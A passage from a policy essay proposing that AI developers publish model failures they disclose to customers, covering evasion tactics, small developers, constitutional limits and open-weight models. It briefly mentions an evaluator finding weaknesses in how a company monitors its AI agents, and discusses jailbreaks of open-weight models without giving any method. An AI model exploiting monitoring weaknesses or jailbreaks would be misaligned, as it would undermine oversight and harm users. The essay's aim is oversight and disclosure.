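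The difficult caveats, such as "We do not recommend version 4.2 for long tables," fall in between. If the developer wrote that because the model had produced wrong figures in tests, it should publish an entry. If it had never tested long tables, it has no failure to report, though customers would benefit from knowing that too. The legal duty could therefore depend on whether a caveat concerns a particular task or version and whether the developer has evidence of failure. Developers might respond by making their caveats more general, and a regulator could check for this by asking to see the tests.

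### Ways around the rule

A developer that wanted to hide a failure from the public could tell its customers by telephone. The call would trigger the duty just as a letter would, but the regulator would need evidence that it took place. The rules could require developers to keep a dated list of the customers they told about each failure, and could give customers a right to report what they heard, whatever their contracts say. If a developer phoned 40 banks, any one of them could then report the failure.

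A developer could also tell customers one at a time and describe the fault a little differently to each. To counter this, the law could count all customers ever told about a failure, so that a second call would start the five-day period even three months after the first. The regulator would sometimes have to decide whether two descriptions concerned the same failure, and could look at whether the developer's engineers were treating them as one problem.

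It is much harder to stop developers from avoiding the duty by telling nobody about a failure. A rule that covers only failures customers are told about gives developers a reason to stay silent, as Microsoft did about the Copilot audit log. The rule therefore needs a companion duty to warn customers, like the one Colorado's new act creates for tools used in important decisions. Outside researchers could report some of the failures that developers still don't disclose. If a researcher sent a FLARE-AI report to both the developer and the register, and the developer did not respond within 30 days, the register could list the failure as unconfirmed.

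Inspectors could also compare a developer's internal records with the public register to find failures it had recorded but not disclosed. Charnock and colleagues describe an early trial of the kind of access inspectors would need. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, placed one person at Anthropic for three weeks to test how the company monitors its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Comparing records would work only if staff wrote failures down. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues when it disclosed the six incidents in September 2026.

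### Small developers

Perault argues in *AI Model Facts* that disclosure rules burden start-ups most, because the law punishes mistakes, so a company has to check every statement carefully, and a start-up may have no lawyer to do it. The article was published by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups. Perault would instead require a short fact sheet, and only from companies that train base models. It would include items such as the release date, supported languages and standard test scores, but not known failures.

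A duty to publish should require less work than many other disclosure rules because the developer has already written to its customers. Suppose a start-up sends 20 notices a year and needs six hours, including a lawyer's time, to turn each one into an entry. That comes to 120 hours, or about three weeks of one person's work. A company of ten people would notice the extra work but could probably manage it.

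The law could exempt developers below both size thresholds. It could give small developers above either threshold 30 days instead of five, unless the failure could cause serious harm. It should also let them use an ordinary web form, since Longpre and colleagues warn that machine-readable reports may favour larger organisations. But any exemption has a drawback, because a hospital that uses a small developer's model needs the warning as much as one that uses a large developer's model.

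Perault also raises a constitutional problem. American courts generally let the government compel commercial statements only if they are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the requirement is not unduly burdensome. A federal appeals court blocked requirements in two California laws, one on assessing online risks to children and one on reporting how social media companies moderate content. In the case about children, it held that the limits apply even when only the government receives the information, so sending notices to a regulator instead of publishing them would not avoid the problem. An error rate and a workaround are factual, but a severity score is closer to an opinion, so the regulator might have to assign it.

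### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer may not know who has. If the developer has no business customers to notify, a duty triggered by customer notices might never apply. For these models, the duty could begin when the developer privately warns an outside party that runs or hosts the model, such as a cloud firm. A hobbyist who gives a model away and warns nobody privately would not have to publish anything.

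The register could replace a customer list. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that organisations could subscribe to flaw reports by label, such as "Llama 3.3" for one of Meta's models. A hospital running its own copy of that model could then receive warnings without Meta knowing that the hospital had it. Other companies may have built on the same weights, so each entry should warn that modified versions may also be affected.

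Companies that adapt an open-weight model also learn of failures that its original developer does not know about. A start-up that adapts a model for hospitals, for example, may be the only company that knows its version confuses two drug names. If it warns two hospitals, it should publish the warning. Perault would exempt such companies from most disclosure because they do not know how the base model was trained. That is a good reason to exempt them from questions about training data, but not from publishing failures they have already disclosed to customers.

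Jailbreaks are a harder problem for open-weight models, which are more vulnerable to manipulation, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The developer cannot repair the copies people already have, so a 60-day wait for a fix makes little sense. The main hosting companies might be able to add filters within two weeks, which is the notice MLCommons gave developers before it published its results. The public entry would then let everyone else add a filter or switch models. The input that triggers the jailbreak would have to stay private for as long as people use the model, which could be many years.
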